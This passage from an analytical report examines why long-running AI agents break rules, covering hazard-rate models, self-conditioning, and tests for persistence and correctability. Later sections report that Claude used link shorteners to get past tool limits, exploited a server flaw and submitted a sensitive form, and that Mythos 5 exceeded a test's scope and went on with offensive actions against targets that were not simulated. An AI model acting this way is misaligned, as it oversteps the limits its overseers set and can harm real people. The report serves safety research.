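The last column shows that extrapolating so far from the middle of a curve is unreliable. Nothing METR measured shows that people fail one in a hundred tasks that take less than a second. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, yet it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them, because accurate estimates would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

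The falling hazard may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and the hazard is constant in each task. The average hazard starts at 35% per hour. After 10 hours, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the average is below 1% per hour, although the hazard has not changed in any task.

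In METR's results, the chance of failure varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of the same length had the same chance of failure, nearly all of them should have given mixed results.

### What the hazard says about forgetting

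If agents lose rules gradually, the hazard of breaking one should rise during a run. Suppose an agent loses a rule at a rate r per hour, and an agent without the rule breaks it at a rate b per hour. If nothing else causes violations, the hazard is

h(t) = r b (e^(−rt) − e^(−bt)) / (b e^(−rt) − r e^(−bt))

With r = 0.1 and b = 1, the hazard starts at zero, reaches about 6% per hour after one hour and levels off at 10%. Compaction would instead make the hazard jump at a particular moment, as in the inbox experiment.

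*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a model of extended reasoning in which the error rate rises linearly with the number of steps. It attributes the rise to weakening attention to earlier results, but it also reports that one error makes the next more likely. This effect, known as self-conditioning, would also cause the error rate to rise, so a rising rate does not prove forgetting.

METR's falling hazard rate does not show that agents remember their instructions. The curve compares tasks of different lengths, not early and late moments in the same run. It also counts every kind of failure, so a larger fall in other errors could hide a growing risk of forgetting an instruction.

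In 20 runs of one task, Serval's 32-billion-parameter model broke a ledger rule within 25 steps in five runs and completed all 400 steps without a mistake in six. As the early failures dropped out, the remaining runs would look increasingly reliable, even if no individual run had improved.

### How much failure comes from lost instructions

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents fail because of self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Published failure analyses mostly count errors of any kind. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48%, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They looked for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes, and they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

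Agents often make errors but recover from many of them. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 79% of runs on one agent benchmark and 96% on another, and did not consistently recover. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered unaided from 56.8% of later errors (76.0% when the later error was of the same type and 47.5% when it was of a different type). *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction is especially likely to miss.

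Tracing a failure to its origin is also difficult. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the individual steps of an agent's run. On the longest quarter of runs, their accuracy at finding the first error dropped more than their accuracy at judging steps in general. A model that misses the first error may identify one of its consequences as the origin of the failure.

Reruns from a saved point just before a violation would give better evidence than labels.

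| Possible cause | Change in the rerun | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lost the rule | Restore the rule's exact text | Violations stop |
| The agent misjudged whether the rule applied | State that it covers this case | Violations stop, although restoring the text alone had no effect |
| Earlier errors led to the violation | Correct the errors and their effects | Violations become rarer |
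| The agent worked around a limit it had recognised | Any of the above | Violations continue |

In compaction experiments, Chen made the change in the first row and found that lost rules caused the violations. In tests where the rule stays in the context, lost text cannot cause violations. The share of failures caused by lost instructions therefore depends heavily on the agent's software and the length of the task, and is unlikely to be a fixed property of a model.

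### Violations that were not lapses of memory

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

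Forgetting is a poor explanation for the workarounds. An agent that uses a link shortener to get past a limit has just encountered that limit and chosen the shortener because of it. Remembering the original task better would not have prevented this and could have made the agent try harder. The case of the sensitive form is less clear, since an agent could submit one after misjudging what it was allowed to do.

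According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

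In an assessment of other incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 had simply misjudged its situation. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were not simulated, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic also found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, except in some cases where they tried to end the task. They pursued this goal without keeping to the limits on how to do so.

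### Persistence and correctability

Developers who try to make goals last longer may make agents harder to redirect. Suppose an agent's goal is a number, and a simple gate moves it a fraction g of the way towards each new message. With g = 0.05, one misleading message moves the goal only 5% of the way, but a user who wants to change the goal has to send 14 messages to move it more than halfway. With g = 0.5, a single message moves it halfway, whether it comes from the user or from a spam email.

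Language models do not average their instructions like this, but the same conflict arises whenever persistence depends only on how long a system has had a goal. Serval's wrong counter value persisted in the same way as a correct one. In the goal reversal tests, two models that had resisted pressure kept pursuing profit after the researchers gave them a different goal.

The trade-off is avoidable, because the GPT-5 models in those tests resisted pressure and also adopted the new goal at once. An agent needs to treat a message according to who sent it and what authority they have. It should keep a spending limit through hundreds of emails that argue against it, but adopt a new limit as soon as the user sets one. A test of persistence alone cannot distinguish such an agent from one that ignores all messages, including the user's.

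Developers therefore need to test, at several points in a long run, whether the agent keeps a rule that nobody mentions, keeps it when someone without authority argues against it, and drops it when the user withdraws it. They should also score each rule separately. Serval's original scoring program gave each line a single label, so once the counter was wrong, the program missed any arithmetic errors on the same lines.

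A developer needs about 300 independent runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that an agent obeys a rule at least 99% of the time. Hundreds of steps from one run would not be a substitute, because an early error can affect all the later steps.

When an agent has made a mistake, the results of Pakhomov and colleagues favour a truthful note over a cleaned-up history. The same approach may help when a user changes a goal. The software could record what changed and which work reflects the old goal, so that the agent does not treat that work as progress on the new one. Stopping an agent should not depend on its memory or judgement. Yue's messages did not stop the agent in her inbox, but software that halts the loop and withdraws access to tools would work whatever the model generated next.
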